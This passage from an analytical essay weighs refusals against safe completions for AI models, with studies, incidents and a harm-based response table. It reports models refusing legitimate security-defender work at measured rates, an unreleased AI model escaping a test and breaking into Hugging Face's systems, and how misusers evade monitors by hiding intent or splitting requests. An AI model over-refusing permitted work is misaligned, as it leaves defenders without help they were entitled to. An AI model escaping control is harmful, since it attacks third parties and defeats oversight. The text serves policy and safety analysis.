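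With safe completions, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so some of the improvement comes from adding an explanation or an alternative. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also preferred safe completions. On requests related to crime, they found the safe-completion version of the smaller model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal version more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's.

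The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. All these tests graded answers separately, so they can't measure how much a misuser could assemble from many safe answers. Liao and colleagues combined models' answers and found that partial help may leave a misuser with more to work with than an outright refusal.

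The change reduces the incentive to disguise requests but doesn't remove it. A misuser who successfully hides a harmful purpose should now get an overview instead of the full details. But OpenAI kept the rule that if a user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy otherwise allows, so a misuser who says nothing about the purpose still gets more than one who admits it.

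OpenAI could remove this difference by giving both people the same general answer. The person who admitted a harmful intention would learn only what everyone else can, and OpenAI would keep a record of that intention. But few companies would want to explain that policy after an attack, and an answer might encourage someone who was still undecided.

Later systems combine safe completions with other responses. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors on GPT-5.3-Codex sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 users can retry a delayed request on a weaker model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, and is meant to make refusals more useful by adding explanations and constructive alternatives. None of these methods stops a misuser from splitting up a project, but someone who gets a useful reply has less reason to leave for a model that keeps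 no logs.

### Refused defenders

Refusals also push honest people elsewhere, especially those whose job is to study attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models refused or gave uselessly vague answers to 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for making systems more secure. All three models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

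Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the statements from the refused requests, the 21.8% fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements caused many of the refusals. The statements may have resembled the false claims that attackers make. However, only about 6% of the requests contained one, so the 21.8% and 13.7% figures are based on fewer than 150 requests.

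In the terrorism tests described earlier, models helped more often when users claimed to be doing research than when they admitted to planning harm. The two studies suggest that both honest and dishonest users get more help if they avoid certain statements about their purpose. If defenders learn not to mention that they're defenders, a reviewer won't have the information that would have cleared them, and an attacker who gives no purpose will look more ordinary.

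Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the disadvantage defenders face when a model refuses to help. The analyst has to do the work by hand, perhaps during an attack, while the attacker uses a model without such limits. The best-known case came in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that when the company tried to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, the leading hosted models blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours what would usually take days.

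Talos later identified the attacker as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped during a test in which OpenAI had deliberately removed its safeguards. The case shows that a refusal can lead a defender to switch to an unguarded model, but it isn't an example of a criminal doing so. Talos says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and recommended that defenders have a private model ready before an attack.

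SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited the incident to argue more broadly that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. He also mentioned a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused.

Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to prepare an alternative, such as software that detects a refusal and sends the same prompt to a model the team controls. The chikungunya platform used much the same design. If ordinary security companies adopt it, a provider will learn little from seeing a refusal followed by no further requests.

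How this affects auditing depends on who leaves. Suppose 10,000 security professionals and 100 misusers share a hosted service, and a monitor flags 80% of the misusers and 1% of the professionals. It raises 180 alarms, of which 44% are correct. If half of the professionals leave for private models, false alarms fall from 100 to 50 and 62% of alarms are correct, so auditing the service becomes easier. But if 90 of the misusers leave as well, the monitor catches only eight misusers and 14% of its alarms are correct.

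The private models would have 5,000 honest users and 90 misusers, so running one would be almost no evidence that a suspect is a misuser. Providers would also lose the complaints about mistaken blocks that help them make their filters more precise. Trusted access will bring defenders back only if it's quick enough to be useful during an attack.

### Choosing a response by the kind of harm

The best response depends on how much harm one successful misuse would do, whether the misuser can get the same help elsewhere, and how long investigators have to intervene.

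| Case | Harm from one success | Substitutes | Time for detection | Most suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen question | Possibly catastrophic and permanent | Many for basic facts, few for the newest models' expertise | Often months, but with few outward signs | Withhold expert detail, then investigate |
| Malware work | Anything from a nuisance to a national breach | Good for short tasks, worse for long attacks | Sometimes only hours | Help with analysis, block live attacks |
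| Bulk fraud | Usually limited for each victim | Almost any model | Weeks or months of repeated activity | Limit help, trace the operation, then ban |

For pathogens, one successful attack could outweigh any intelligence the provider gained by answering. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give a malicious user help unavailable anywhere else. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 it made the filter more precise and cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about health and education now reach Fable 5. Passing the rest to the weaker model withholds the newest capability, and the provider can still read what the user does next.

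The case for withholding answers gets weaker as open-weight models catch up. That is a reason to spend less effort on blocking textbook virology and more on investigating accounts that ask for unusual combinations of that material. It still doesn't justify answering someone who has announced a plan to kill people.

Malware requests need a finer distinction because defenders and attackers ask about the same code. Explaining malware already in circulation helps the defender at least as much as the attacker. In a long attack on a live system, the hosted model's advantage is larger, and watching is risky because attacks move quickly. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Reviewing alarms the next morning would be too late, so a provider should block these actions automatically and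 have a person examine the account afterwards.

The intelligence argument works best for bulk fraud. Writing a persuasive message takes no special capability, so a refusal does little to hinder the fraudster. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts, since banned by OpenAI, whose users posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials. Schemes like these need a steady flow of messages, which gives investigators many chances to notice them and identify the victims. A provider that bans the first account it finds may only prompt the fraudsters to open another. It would do better to spend a few days linking the accounts and warning the banks involved, then close all the accounts at once.
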